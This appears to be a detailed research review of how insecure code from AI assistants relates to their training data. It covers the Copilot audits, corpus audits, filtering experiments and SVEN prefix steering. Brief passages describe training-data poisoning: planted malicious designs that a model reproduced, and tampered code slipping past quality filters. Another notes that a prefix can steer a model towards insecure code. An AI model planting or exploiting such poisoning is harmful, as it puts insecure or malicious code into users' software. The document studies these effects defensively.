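There is better evidence that adding a secure function to the prompt helped. None of the 18 programs generated from that prompt were vulnerable. The 14 prompts other than the control and the two with an added function gave 129 vulnerable programs out of 346, or 37%. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 18 would be about 1 in 4,500. The other prompt with an added function differed only in that the function was insecure, and it gave 17 vulnerable programs out of 18. The probability of a gap this large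 arising by chance is below one in a hundred million.

These figures are approximate because the test assumes independent samples, whereas the team used a list from Copilot after removing duplicates. An effect this large should remain despite that problem, but the evidence for it comes from a single task with one example of each kind of neighbour.

The other differences could easily be due to chance. The control's 24% was probably low by chance, since prompts that differed from it only trivially averaged 37%. The 40% for "in a secure manner" is close to that average. The phrase showed no sign of helping, but 25 completions are too few to show that it did harm, and later researchers tested such instructions on many more tasks. The difference between the two authors' names is larger, at 4 of 25 and 11 of 24, with a $p$ of about 0.03. But 17 prompts make 136 possible pairs, and a few of those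 would differ this much by chance.

Adding the neighbouring function tested the effect of real security flaws in the prompt, whereas Chen and colleagues had tested Codex with ordinary bugs. Copilot wrote the secure query in 19 of 25 attempts at the control, but almost never did so with an insecure query nearby. Pearce and colleagues suggested that vulnerable SQL in a project is the strongest predictor of more vulnerable SQL in the same project, so a model trained to continue files would pick up the pattern. Some of the effect may also be copying, since the added function served as a template.

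Reading the database login from environment variables had nearly eliminated hard-coded credentials in the moderator scenario, but here it left SQL injection about as common as before. The counts are more consistent with the model having learned separate cues for each secure habit than with it having learned general care, which would be expected to improve the handling of both passwords and queries. However, samples this small would not reveal a modest general effect.

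### What the 40% figure measures

As in similar studies, the researchers chose scenarios that invite a particular mistake, so the 40% is not a rate for everyday code. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary published with the paper's 2025 reprint, also notes that the test programs are synthetic and that the share of unsafe code in practice might differ. Each distinct program also counts equally in the total, however likely Copilot was to suggest it.

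Fu and colleagues found security weaknesses in about 30% of the snippets they examined from real projects, which developers had generated with Copilot and two other assistants, according to *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026). This figure is close to the audit's partly by coincidence, because the study looked for any of dozens of weaknesses in each snippet, while the audit looked for one at a time.

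Copilot is also a difficult subject for studying what pretraining teaches, because nobody outside GitHub could tell how much of the result came from the pretrained model and how much from the product around it. GitHub did not disclose the default sampling settings or how it chose which lines of the file to send to the model, and it could change the model at any time. This problem affects the comparisons between prompts less than the overall rate, because all 17 prompts went through the same product.

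The audit also did not give the same 89 scenarios to human programmers, so its 40% rate of vulnerable code does not show that Copilot was worse than the programmers whose code it was trained on.

### Copilot compared with human programmers

Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, tested Copilot on past vulnerabilities from real projects. They used a public dataset of C and C++ vulnerabilities that records both the faulty code and its repair, and selected 153 recent cases in which the repair changed one continuous block of one file. For each case, they deleted the faulty lines and everything after them, let Copilot continue the file, and kept its first code suggestion.

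Copilot reproduced the original vulnerability in 51 cases (33%) and wrote the repaired version in 39 (25%). Some of these suggestions exactly matched the flawed or repaired code, and three graduate students classified others by which version they resembled. In the remaining 63 cases (41%), the suggestion resembled neither, and nobody judged whether it was secure. Asare and colleagues concluded that Copilot is not as bad as human developers at introducing vulnerabilities.

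The design can't support that conclusion, because the sample includes only cases where a human had already failed. Suppose two programmers each make a mistake in 10% of tasks, independently of each other. If a researcher gives the second programmer only the tasks that the first got wrong, the second will fail in 10% of them and look far better, although the two are equally careful. A fair comparison would also need tasks that humans had completed securely, to measure how often Copilot introduced a flaw of its own. Copilot's failure rate on this sample is also uncertain, and could be anywhere between 33% and 75% depending on how many of the 63 unjudged cases were insecure.

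The experiment is more useful as evidence of what Copilot had learned. When its code matched one of the two known versions, it reproduced the flawed one slightly more often, in 51 cases compared with 39 for the repaired one. Copilot wrote the repair for 16% of vulnerabilities published in 2017 and 41% of those published in 2019, while the share of flaws it reproduced stayed between 31% and 34%. Among the suggestions that matched either version, Asare and colleagues found that Copilot always repeated the flaw when the mistake was poor checking of input. For null pointers, which had been the worst category in the audit, it wrote the repair more often than the flaw. Both versions of the code may have been in Copilot's training data, and some of the matches may be memorised text.

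Experiments with people avoid selecting only human failures, but they measure a programmer with an assistant, not the model alone. In *Lost at C*, Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned students to write a shopping-list program in C with or without suggestions from a Codex model. Among the 58 who completed code for analysis, those with the assistant produced critical security bugs at a rate no more than 10% above the others. Students in the assisted group had written 63% of the bugs in their programs themselves, and 36% were in suggestions they had accepted.

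Other studies have had mixed results. *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) found that, across a range of security tasks, people with an assistant wrote significantly less secure code and were more likely to believe it was secure. A follow-up by Asare's group, *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (2023), found no major difference on an easier problem and somewhat more secure code with Copilot on a harder one.

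The most recent of these experiments used a much newer model, GPT-4o. Mousavi and colleagues gave 44 professional developers two Java tasks, one to do with Copilot and one without, and told them that security would count. For the harder task, Copilot raised the share who produced working code from 45% to 91%. But none of the programs in the security review was fully secure, with or without Copilot. Professional developers evidently don't write very secure code for tasks like these without help, and there is no consistent evidence that assistants make it less secure.

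### The 2023 replication

*Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code* (Majdinasab, Bishop and colleagues, 2023) repeated the audit's 29 Python scenarios with a newer version of Copilot. Of 411 programs, 112 (27%) were vulnerable, compared with 38% of the Python programs in the original audit. The replication gives the original figure as 36.5%, apparently because 11 vulnerable programs in one scenario were miscopied as 1.

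Copilot itself had changed in the meantime. GitHub (2023) announced in February that it had moved to a new Codex model and that Copilot now also used the code after the cursor. It had also added a filter that used a language model to approximate a static analysis tool and block insecure suggestions before the user saw them. The filter targeted hard-coded credentials, SQL injection and path traversal.

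The results only partly match that list. Programs with hard-coded credentials fell from 23 of 65 to none of 47. SQL injection disappeared from one scenario but rose in another, from 12 of 25 to 19 of 27. Some weaknesses the filter did not target became more common. Unsafe loading of YAML data, which can let an attacker run code, rose from 20 of 68 programs to 35 of 57.

Changes in the method may account for much of the apparent improvement. The custom CodeQL queries for hard-coded credentials and for one path traversal scenario did not work with the newer version of CodeQL, so the team substituted others. In the password scenarios, the vulnerable share fell from 40 of 61 programs to 3 of 46, but Majdinasab and colleagues write that they did not consider the strength of the hashing algorithm there. Weak hashing had made most of the 2021 programs in those scenarios vulnerable. They also report,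 however, that the top suggestions used more secure hashing than before.

Without these seven scenarios, the share of vulnerable programs is 34% in the original and 35% in the replication. The comparison depends heavily on how the scenarios are weighted, because the number of valid programs per scenario changed a lot. If each of the remaining 22 scenarios has equal weight, the share falls from 36% to 27%. Copilot had probably improved on some tasks, but these data don't establish by how much.

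Even a clear improvement would be weak evidence about pretraining, because the filter acts after the model has written its code. In November 2023, GitHub's *Universe 2023* still described the filter as part of Copilot. To separate the effects of training on public code from those of a company's later additions, researchers need models whose training data and parameters they can inspect.

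## Flaws in public code and what happens when they are filtered out

Pearce and colleagues blamed Copilot's weak password hashing on old public code, and Chen and colleagues proposed filtering insecure code out of the training data. Both ideas rest on the assumption that models learn to write insecure code from their training data. This is hard to prove, though it is a natural assumption to make about a model trained to copy the proportions in its data.

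Flaws in a training set show only that a model could have learned them there. Finding the same flaws in the model's output is better evidence that it did, but they may have other causes. *Broken by Default* (2026) found that models consistently failed to guard against overflow when a C program calculates how much memory to request, and attributed this to public C code, which mostly lacks such guards. But a model might also omit the guard because the program runs without it. *Investigating The Smells of LLM Generated Code* (2025) found that signs of poor design in generated code correlate highly with those in human code and suggested that the training data causes them, but some tasks may lead to messy code whoever writes it.

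A much better test is to train two models in the same way on data that differs only in its insecure code. Such tests are rare. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 papers on code quality and training data and found ten that link vulnerable training code to insecure output, but several of these only audit data or compare outputs. The review also describes a controlled pretraining experiment in which removing code that fails to compile made the model's programs correct more often, with the model's design and the amount of training held fixed. The experiment did not measure security.

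### Old versions in The Stack v2

*Cracks in The Stack* (Jahanshahi and Mockus, 2025) audited The Stack v2, a newer version of the public training collection that Ji and colleagues described. It checked what later happened to each file rather than searching the code for insecure patterns.

Git, the system most open-source projects use to record changes, gives every version of a file a fingerprint computed from its contents. Jahanshahi and Mockus matched the fingerprints of 583 million file versions in The Stack v2 to World of Code, a research archive of nearly all public open-source projects. The archive records every change from one version of a file to the next, in any project, so they could find a correction even if someone had made it in a copy of the file in another project.

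The researchers counted a change as a bug fix if its description contained a word such as "fix", "bug" or "error", and as a fix for a publicly listed vulnerability if the description also contained a CVE number. CVE lists particular vulnerabilities in particular products, unlike CWE, which catalogues types of weakness. The researchers examined both the full collection and a smaller one from which its makers had removed near-duplicates and low-quality files.

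| | Full collection | Smaller collection |
|---|---|---|
| File versions | 582.9 million | 87.2 million |
| Share with a newer version | 17.30% | 10.18% |
| Share of those that a bug fix changed | 17.31% | 14.36% |
| Share of those bug fixes that name a CVE | 2.36% | 1.88% |

Each percentage, including the 2.36%, is a share of the row above, not of the whole collection. Multiplying the shares suggests that about 3% of the file versions in the full collection later received a bug fix and about 0.07% received a fix for a listed vulnerability. These estimates are rough because the last two rows come from a random sample of changes, which is more likely to include files that people changed often. In a complete count of the smaller collection, the team found 19,944 file versions that later received a fix for a listed vulnerability, or about 1 in 4,400. The fixes named 6,947 different vulnerabilities.

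Many of these fixes were made years before The Stack v2 came out in 2024. Half of the changes that updated a file were made in June 2020 or earlier. Jahanshahi and Mockus therefore propose replacing outdated files with their corrected versions, which would remove known flaws without shrinking the collection.

The counts wrongly include some files, but they probably miss far more. When the team checked 20 supposed bug fixes, 3 were not clearly fixes. A change that mentions a CVE can also alter files that never contained the flaw, and the method counts those too. But many vulnerabilities never receive a CVE number, and programmers often fix one without mentioning it. The method also can't detect flaws in a file that nobody has changed, and about 58% of the file versions in the full collection had no earlier or later version. Jahanshahi and Mockus suspect that such files are of low quality because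 few people used them, but they acknowledge that this is an inference. They also acknowledge having no direct evidence that the flaws they found affect what models write.

Audits with static analysis report much higher shares. *Taught by the Flawed* (Xia and Alalfi, 2025) ran Bandit on 113,811 Python functions from GitHub, and it flagged 6,965 (6%). *Quality In, Quality Out* (Improta, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) ran Semgrep on 4.4 million Python functions from The Stack, and it reported some kind of quality problem in 4.98% and a security problem in about 1%. The tools count different things. Bandit, for instance, flags any web request that has no time limit.

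None of these shares predicts how often a model will write insecure code when a task invites it. Most functions never touch a database, so they can't contain SQL injection. Suppose 1% of the functions in a training set build a query unsafely and another 1% build one safely. An audit would find only 1% of the functions vulnerable, but a model that learned the proportions and had to write a query would do it unsafely half the time. Predicting how often a model will make a given mistake would require knowing how much of the code that does the same job is insecure, which none of the three audits measured. So a low overall rate in the training data is compatible with the 40% that Pearce and colleagues found in scenarios chosen to invite mistakes.

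### An experiment with five prompts

Xia and Alalfi then tested whether removing the flagged functions makes a model's code more secure. They took a quarter of the Python functions in CodeSearchNet, a collection of functions paired with descriptions of what they do, and stripped the comments. One training set contained all 113,811 functions and the other only the 106,846 that passed Bandit. Some of the removed functions used MD5, had passwords written into the source or built SQL queries from raw text. Xia and Alalfi did not check by hand how many of Bandit's warnings were correct.

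They then trained two copies of CodeT5, an already pretrained model, one on each set, with the same settings and five passes through the data. To save memory, they cut inputs off at 1,024 characters, which removed the ends of some longer functions.

For the test, Xia and Alalfi wrote five short descriptions of tasks in which a security mistake is easy to make. They gave each description to each model three times, but the output was identical every time, so the results are based on five programs per model. They judged the programs by hand and checked them with Bandit.

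| Task | Correctness (both models) | Security, trained on all code | Security, trained on filtered code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt a string with a key | Incorrect | Could not judge | Could not judge |
| Check whether a user exists in an SQL database | Correctable | Insecure | Secure |
| Run a shell command | Incorrect | Could not judge | Could not judge |
| Evaluate an expression | Incorrect | Could not judge | Could not judge |
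| Load data from a file | Correct | Secure | Secure |

The security result consists of one difference between two programs. For the database task, the model trained on all the code inserted the username directly into the query, while the model trained on filtered code used placeholders, as a parameterised query does. Filtering should ideally produce this change, but the second program also repeated the same condition many times and had broken quotation marks. Even with those repaired, it would report that a user exists whether or not the query found one. Such a function hardly counts as secure, and a single pair of programs could easily differ by chance.

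On the five prompts, each model wrote one correct program, one correctable program and three incorrect ones. Xia and Alalfi had expected the filtered model to do worse because it was trained on less data, and they treat the result as disproving this. Five prompts are too few to disprove it, especially when both models failed at three of them. In some of the failures, the models repeated a meaningless check dozens of times and never reached the task.

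Xia and Alalfi report in their abstract that the filtered model's code had fewer security issues, but in their results section they more accurately call the evidence weak. The experiment shows how researchers could test filtering, but it provides almost no evidence about whether filtering helps.

### The same test on 4.4 million functions

Improta and colleagues had run a similar test earlier in 2025 on a far larger scale. They trained one copy of the 1.3-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-Coder on 4,413,130 functions with descriptions. They trained a second copy on the same set after removing 219,723 functions in which Semgrep had found a problem and 37,253 that were not valid Python. Of Semgrep's 686 rules, 582 concerned security and the rest covered things like maintainability. Each copy then wrote the same 551,641 functions, and they checked the results with Semgrep.

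| | Before this training | Trained on all functions | Trained on filtered functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with at least one problem | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Security problems (approximate number) | 5,150 | 5,030 | 2,760 |
| Functions that were not valid Python | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| HumanEval problems solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

Filtering the training code reduced the number of security problems by about 45%, with no significant loss on HumanEval. The problem counts are calculated from the totals and percentages in the paper. This is good evidence that the code a model trains on affects the problems in the code it writes, because the two copies of the model started from the same point and did the same task. Each copy wrote more than half a million functions, so chance can't explain the difference.

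One pair of outputs closely resembles the invented password example. When asked to hash a vehicle's listing number, the model trained on unfiltered code used MD5 and the model trained on filtered code used SHA-256. Semgrep counts this as a security improvement, but its rules don't always match what is secure. A listing number is not usually secret, so MD5 might do no harm here, and SHA-256 on its own would still be a poor choice for passwords.

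The experiment's main weakness is that it used Semgrep both to select the training data and to grade the results. Any flaw Semgrep has no rule for stays in the training data and goes uncounted in the output. Improta and colleagues checked 400 alarms by hand and judged 97.75% of them correct, so false alarms probably explain little of the result, but they did not measure how many flaws Semgrep missed. Lunghi and colleagues later found that programs written with the help of a tool's alarms often triggered fewer alarms without being measurably more secure, and something similar could have happened here.

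The model trained on filtered code still wrote code with about 2,760 security problems, even though Semgrep had found none in its new training data. Some may come from the model's original training on 2 trillion tokens, which the filter did not cover. That could also explain why security problems fell by less than other kinds, which fell by about 71%. Other problems may not have come from the data. For example, the model trained on all the functions often wrote conditional statements whose two branches did the same thing, a mistake that was rare in the human-written code.

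### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Neither experiment filtered the pretraining data. Improta and colleagues started with the instruction-tuned version of DeepSeek-Coder, although they call it "pre-trained only". Their training added at most about 4.5 billion tokens, or 0.2% of what the model had already been trained on. Because this training came last and used only Python functions in the format of the test, it probably had far more influence than its size suggests.

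The effect of filtering a whole pretraining set could be larger, because the model would not have already learned insecure patterns from earlier training. It could also be smaller, because tutorials and forum answers contain insecure code too, and a filter that only handles source files would leave it in. Large models also generalise better than small ones, so a large model might infer an insecure method from other examples, or learn a secure one from documentation even if most programmers ignore it.

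The direction of the effect probably carries over to large models, because the training formula is the same for models of every size. The pretraining experiment on code that does not compile also supports this. But there is little basis for applying the 45% reduction to a large model, and none for taking any number from the five prompts.

### What a filter can't remove

The first limit on filtering is that detectors miss some flawed files. In the invented password example, 700 of the thousand files use `md5` and 300 use `scrypt`. Suppose the detector raises no false alarms. With 79% recall, which Bhatt and colleagues measured for their detector, it would remove 553 of the `md5` files. That would leave 147 `md5` files out of 447, so a model that learned the proportions would choose `md5` 33% of the time, or about 3% at temperature 0.2. With 20.7% recall, the figure for CodeQL's 2026 release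 on a large set of C and C++ cases, 555 `md5` files would remain. The model would then choose `md5` 65% of the time, or about 96% at temperature 0.2.

An imperfect filter can work very well if it makes the secure method the most common one in the training data, but otherwise it can do almost nothing. Real detectors also miss some kinds of flaws more than others. They may catch nearly every use of `md5` by name but miss all the flaws they have no rule for, so a filtered model could improve greatly on some weaknesses and not at all on others.

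A strict filter also removes secure code that the tools flag by mistake. These false alarms are most likely in code that handles databases, passwords or files, so the model loses many good examples of the tasks for which it most needs them. In data like RiskyPy, where the tools flagged most of the secure programs too, removing every flagged file would leave few examples of any kind.

Other flaws depend on the rest of the program. A function that deletes a customer's account may be safe in one application, where the calling code has already checked the user's permission, and dangerous in another. Xia and Alalfi gave Bandit one function at a time, so it could not have distinguished the two cases. Filtering by file would also miss the weaknesses that Pearce and colleagues had to leave out of their audit. The version histories that Jahanshahi and Mockus used can reveal some of these flaws, since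 a programmer who fixes one has seen the whole program, but only flaws that somebody has already noticed.

Even a perfect filter would only change which examples the model sees. Training rewards the model for predicting the remaining files, but it doesn't teach the model that the removed methods are wrong. A model that has seen only parameterised queries will tend to write them, but it will not have learned why the alternative is dangerous. It may not respond safely when a user's project is full of unsafe queries. Copilot nearly always wrote another unsafe query in that situation. The model may also be worse at finding flaws in existing code, because examples of flaws are useful for that task.

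Chen and colleagues suggested labelling files by quality instead, which could avoid part of this problem. The model would see both secure and insecure code and learn which label goes with each, and a developer could then put the "secure" label in every prompt. Context in a prompt can already affect the security of a model's code, since importing `bcrypt` was enough to make Copilot's password code much safer. But the labels would have to come from the same imperfect detectors, and any insecure code they mislabelled would teach the model that such code is secure.

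### Leaked credentials and tampered data

Public code also contains real secrets, such as passwords and access keys that programmers uploaded by mistake. Models can memorise and reproduce them. *Bridging Generation and Training* (2026) cites a study that extracted 1,076 apparently real secrets from code models, although nobody has traced them to particular training files. Models are much more likely to memorise text that appears many times, so removing duplicates from the training data reduces the risk, according to the survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). Developers can also find and mask secrets in the data, but detectors will miss some that have unusual formats.

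Leaking passwords from the training data is a different problem from writing passwords into source code, which Pearce and colleagues tested. If a developer replaces every real password in the training data with a placeholder, the model can't leak those passwords. But it still trains on programs with placeholders where the passwords were, so it may still learn to write passwords into source code.

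Some developers now filter secrets out of their training data. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes an open recipe for midtraining, a stage between pretraining and later tuning. The recipe drops whole repositories that contain server secrets, such as cloud keys, but masks the keys that mobile and web projects often include in code sent to users' devices. It also drops code in Python 2, an obsolete version of the language, which probably removes some old, insecure methods as a side effect.

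Public data can also contain code that someone has deliberately tampered with. In a controlled experiment that He, Zhang and colleagues review, researchers added malicious hardware designs to a model's training data, and the model reproduced the malicious behaviour. Improta and colleagues cite a study in which researchers fine-tuned models on small datasets with different shares of vulnerable functions and found that the share of vulnerable functions in the output grew more than proportionally. These experiments are some of the clearest evidence that flaws in data can cause flaws in output, but the researchers chose the examples to test this effect. Ordinary mistakes scattered across millions of files may have a weaker effect.

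Common quality filters do little to keep out deliberately corrupted code. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran such code through the data-cleaning filters for StarCoder2, an open code model, and 93.6% of it passed. Nearly all of it was valid in its programming language, so filters that mainly check form, like those for Codex, had little basis for rejecting it.

### The case for security in pretraining

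*From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* argues that security should be addressed during pretraining. It attributes insecure output to the training data and says that later tuning faces "an uphill battle" once a model has absorbed insecure patterns. It recommends cleaning the data with pattern rules and trained classifiers, supported by manual spot checks. It also recommends changing what the model is trained to do, for example by adding examples in which a model declines a dangerous request. Those examples address misuse rather than the security of ordinary code.

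The survey also points out that no widely adopted standard requires the makers of training sets to check for known weaknesses or exposed secrets. Software companies increasingly have to list the components in their products, but a company that trains a model on someone else's data must either trust that data or check terabytes of code itself. A shared audit would let companies divide this work, and the audit of The Stack v2 suggests much of it could be automated.

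The evidence for the main claim is weaker. The survey cites many studies showing that models write insecure code, which is consistent with the training data being the cause, but these studies don't test that explanation. One of its references for pretraining measures, *Safety Pretraining*, is about the safety of language models in general, and another studies examples placed in prompts, which leave the training data unchanged. The survey reports no comparison between code models pretrained with and without insecure code. It also claims that more powerful models are often better at reproducing insecure patterns, but Chen and colleagues found no robust trend with model size in their small test.

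The survey does not treat pretraining as enough, either. It argues that training a model to predict common code fits poorly with the goal of writing secure code, and that models often fail to apply what they have learned about security. It therefore calls tuning after pretraining "critical and necessary". The two recommendations are compatible, but they compete for money. Tuning an existing model costs a tiny fraction of what pretraining a new one does, so developers have tested tuning far more often.

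No developer of a model published in 2026 seems to have filtered the model's pretraining code for security. *daVinci-LLM* (2026), which documents its pretraining in unusual detail, describes filters that remove low-quality and uninformative code but mentions none for vulnerabilities. The midtraining recipe filters out secrets but not insecure methods. Few companies disclose much about their data, so some may filter for security without announcing it. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) scored 41 model releases on 24 disclosure requirements for pretraining, and the releases that published their parameters but not their full training process met an average of 5.19.

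An informative experiment would pretrain two moderately sized models on the same code, except that one model's data would leave out the files a detector flags. It would then test both models with exploits or human reviewers instead of that detector. A third model could train on all the files with labels. Until someone runs such a test, the evidence supports cleaning the data as a precaution, but we can't tell how much less insecure code large models would write as a result.

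## SVEN: steering a pretrained model towards secure code

Filtering changes what a model learns. Researchers can also study pretraining by testing how little they need to add to a finished model to make its code more secure. If a tiny addition is enough, the model probably learned the secure methods during pretraining but used them too rarely. *Large Language Models for Code* (He and Vechev, 2023) describes the best-known experiment of this kind, which used a method called SVEN.

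The SVEN experiments mainly used CodeGen, an open code model, in versions with 350 million, 2.7 billion and 6.1 billion parameters. CodeGen is a base model, so its results are more informative about pretraining than Copilot's are.

### How a learned prefix works

When CodeGen reads a token $x_t$, it computes a set of numbers called a hidden state, $h_t$, from that token and all the earlier hidden states:

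$$h_t = \text{LM}(x_t, h_{<t})$$

The model predicts the next token from the hidden states it has computed so far. SVEN puts a few artificial hidden states, called a prefix, before the first token, where there is normally nothing. Training adjusts the numbers in the prefix and leaves every parameter of the model fixed. The prefix acts a little like a comment at the top of a file, since it influences every later prediction, but its numbers need not match any words.

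For the 2.7-billion-parameter model, the prefix is eight positions long. It contains about 2.5 million numbers, equal to 0.094% of the model's parameter count, and took an hour to train. Removing it restores the original model exactly. He and Vechev also showed that a prefix could shift the model towards insecure code.

### Training on real security fixes

The training data came from GitHub. Each example pairs two versions of one function, from before and after a programmer fixed a vulnerability. The 803 pairs are in Python, C or C++ and cover nine weaknesses from MITRE's top 25, including SQL injection, path traversal and reading past the end of an array. He and Vechev trained on about 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for validation.

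He and Vechev checked the fixes by hand because the existing collections were full of errors. One collection was built by searching descriptions of changes for keywords, so it listed a change that only renamed a directory as a fix for path traversal. Other changes mixed a real fix with unrelated tidying, or relied on a function that exists in only one project. For comparison, they also trained a prefix on all 15,207 pairs in the unchecked data. It did worse at producing both secure code and working code, despite having about 19 times as many examples.

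Most of the code in a pair is the same in both versions. In one example, the fix passes a web page's content through `markupsafe.escape`, which neutralises any code hidden in it, and changes nothing else. He and Vechev therefore marked each token with $m_t = 1$ if the fix had changed it and $m_t = 0$ if not. Two of the three quantities that training minimises are

$$L_{\text{LM}} = -\sum_t m_t \log P(x_t \mid h_{<t}, \text{sec})$$

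$$L_{\text{KL}} = \sum_t (1 - m_t)\, \text{KL}\big(P(x \mid h_{<t}, \text{sec}) \,\|\, P(x \mid h_{<t})\big)$$

where "sec" means that the secure prefix is in place. $L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual next-token loss, applied only to the changed tokens of the secure version. KL measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, so minimising $L_{\text{KL}}$ keeps the model's other predictions close to what they were. A third quantity pushes down the probability of the insecure code that the fix replaced. When the team treated every token as relevant to security, the prefix controlled security less well than with any of the other ways of marking tokens they tried.

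### Results on the nine weaknesses

He and Vechev adapted 18 test scenarios from Pearce and colleagues' audit of Copilot, two for each weakness. They largely followed the audit's procedure, sampling at temperature 0.4 and using CodeQL for all the checks, and repeated it ten times.

Without the prefix, the 2.7-billion-parameter model's code was secure 59.1% of the time. With it, the figure was 92.3%. Both are averages over the 18 scenarios, and they match the counts in the paper's appendix to within rounding. The other two sizes of CodeGen rose from about 60% to more than 85%. These six scenarios show how much the effect varied:

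| Scenario | Secure without prefix | Secure with prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Remove an email address from a database | 66% | 100% |
| Run a system command to look up a user | 8% | 94% |
| Greet a user by name on a web page | 28% | 100% |
| Request memory for a buffer and fill it | 29% | 93% |
| Request memory for a record and fill it | 0% | 48% |
| Save data to a buffer and a file | 91% | 80% |

The column without the prefix is more informative about pretraining. CodeGen wrote secure code at least some of the time in 17 of the 18 scenarios. The exception was the record scenario, where it never checked that its request for memory had succeeded. It did check this in 29% of its programs for the buffer scenario, so it had learned how.

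The team also reused the audit's 17 versions of one SQL injection prompt. With the prefix, every valid program was secure across all 17, including the version with an insecure query nearby, where Copilot had nearly always failed.

### Secure code that doesn't work

On HumanEval, the prefix lowered the share of problems that the 2.7-billion-parameter model solved in one attempt from 14.0% to 11.7%. With 100 attempts, the share barely changed, from 41.6% to 41.0%. He and Vechev considered this loss acceptable. But they measured security and correctness on different tasks, so they could not tell whether the secure programs worked.

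Fu, Baker and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Decoding for Secure Code Generation*, tested the same programs for both correctness and security. They wrote unit tests for 91 prompts covering 34 weakness types, and checked security with two static analysers, CodeQL and Sonar. They ran the 2.7-billion-parameter CodeGen with and without the prefix that He and Vechev released.

| | Without prefix | With prefix |
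|---|---|---|
| Valid programs with no weakness found | 53.65% | 71.91% |
| Programs that work | 49.89% | 42.95% |
| Working programs that are secure | 40.86% | 51.80% |
| Programs that work and are secure | 26.07% | 29.14% |

SVEN's prefix raised the share of secure code by 18 percentage points, but the share that was both secure and working rose by only 3 points. On a prompt for a web page that greets a user, the secure share rose from 22.8% to 100%, while the share that was both secure and working fell from 18% to 4%. On a database prompt, the share that was both secure and working fell by 74 points, and the model often left its SQL queries incomplete. This prompt closely resembles the 17 versions from the audit, so some of the perfect scores in the audit may come from queries that do nothing useful.

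Dai, Xu and Tao (2025) found the same problem in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* when they applied SVEN to five other open models. On 1,140 Python tasks, SVEN reduced every model's share of programs that were both secure and working. With DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, it turned 69 working but insecure programs into ones that passed the security scanners but no longer worked. In 75% of these, the model had simply left out the risky code.

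So 92.3% overstates how often the prefix led CodeGen to complete a task securely. The rise from 41% to 52% among working programs measures the prefix's effect better, and is still substantial for a prefix this small.

### What the prefix could have taught

A prefix of 2.5 million parameters, trained for an hour on 1,440 programs, is unlikely to have taught CodeGen secure programming from scratch. Secure coding therefore fits Chen and colleagues' description of a latent ability. The prefix could also shift CodeGen towards either secure or insecure code, which suggests that the model had already learned patterns of both.

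The counts without the prefix make this explanation more convincing. If a model already picks the secure method 8% of the time, training only has to make that choice more likely, which takes much less information than teaching the method.

Research on learned prefixes in general suggests the same. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) argues that a prefix can bring out skills a pretrained model already has but can't teach it substantially new ones. According to *Skill Neologisms* (2026), a learned prompt works only if the task is close enough to what the model was pretrained on. The 2025 paper acknowledges that it is hard to decide what counts as new for a model trained on so much text.

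There is also evidence that a prefix can learn something by itself. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) attached one to a copy of the language model GPT-2 with random parameters, so the model had no ability for the prefix to bring out. The prefix still did much better than chance, apparently by learning which answer was most common. SVEN's prefix could have learned simple rules in a similar way, such as adding a check after every request for memory, and it has ample room for nine such rules.

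### Weaknesses the prefix was not trained on

Testing the prefix on weaknesses outside the nine it was trained on can help to separate these explanations. It should help with most of them if it brought out a general tendency to write secure code, but should do little if it learned only nine narrow rules.

He and Vechev tested the 2.7-billion-parameter model on two further groups of scenarios. The first had 12 scenarios covering four new weaknesses, and the secure share rose from 53.4% to 77.1%. The second had 17 scenarios covering 13 new weaknesses, and the secure share rose only from 49.1% to 57.3%. Most of the second group's gain came from five scenarios, one of which asked for code to hash a password. In the first group, the secure share for saving a file with restricted access fell by about 20 points.

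One success shows how the prefix may work. The task was to load YAML data from a user, which is dangerous with `yaml.load` and much safer with `yaml.safe_load`. The prefix made the safe call more likely, although `safe_load` appears nowhere in the prefix's training data, so CodeGen must have learned that function in pretraining. The prefix's training data does contain other functions whose names begin with `safe_`, and He and Vechev think this is probably why the prefix helped. If so, the prefix drew on CodeGen's knowledge of `safe_load` through a superficial similarity in names.

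Fu and colleagues' results also suggest that the benefit is limited outside the nine weaknesses used in training. With the prefix, 51% of programs were both secure and working on prompts for those weaknesses, compared with 28% on the other prompts. But they give no matching figures for CodeGen without the prefix, so the other prompts may be harder.

The evidence favours an explanation between the two. CodeGen seems to have learned many separate secure methods, and the prefix made it use those that the prefix's training examples covered or resembled. It is much less clear that pretraining gave the model a general concept of secure code that a prefix could activate. The results from varied prompts in the Copilot audit support the same conclusion.

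An experiment that did not train the model supports the first half of this conclusion. Fu and colleagues made CodeGen include certain phrases in its output, such as `yaml.safe_load`, and avoid others. These constraints raised the share of programs that were both secure and working from 34% to 51%, compared with the same sampling method without them, while the share that worked stayed at 61%. The researchers specified the phrases, but CodeGen still had to write a working program around them.

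### Security inside the model

Researchers have since looked for a general sense of security in the numbers that models compute as they write. Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026), in *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, gave models pairs of secure and insecure snippets as possible answers to a question, and recorded the internal activity that went with each answer. They then subtracted the average for insecure answers from the average for secure ones:

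$$v = \mu_{\text{secure}} - \mu_{\text{insecure}}$$

For Llama3.1-8B, $v$ is a list of 4,096 numbers, and 50 pairs were enough to calculate it. Adding $v$ to the model's activations at one layer while it writes code is a much smaller intervention than SVEN's prefix and requires no training.

On Fu and colleagues' 91 prompts, this raised the share of programs that were both secure and working in all six models tested, by 0.9 to 7.5 percentage points. The smallest gain, for the base model StarCoder2-7B, was within the margin of error, but the share of its working programs that were secure rose more clearly, from 56.3% to 61.0%.

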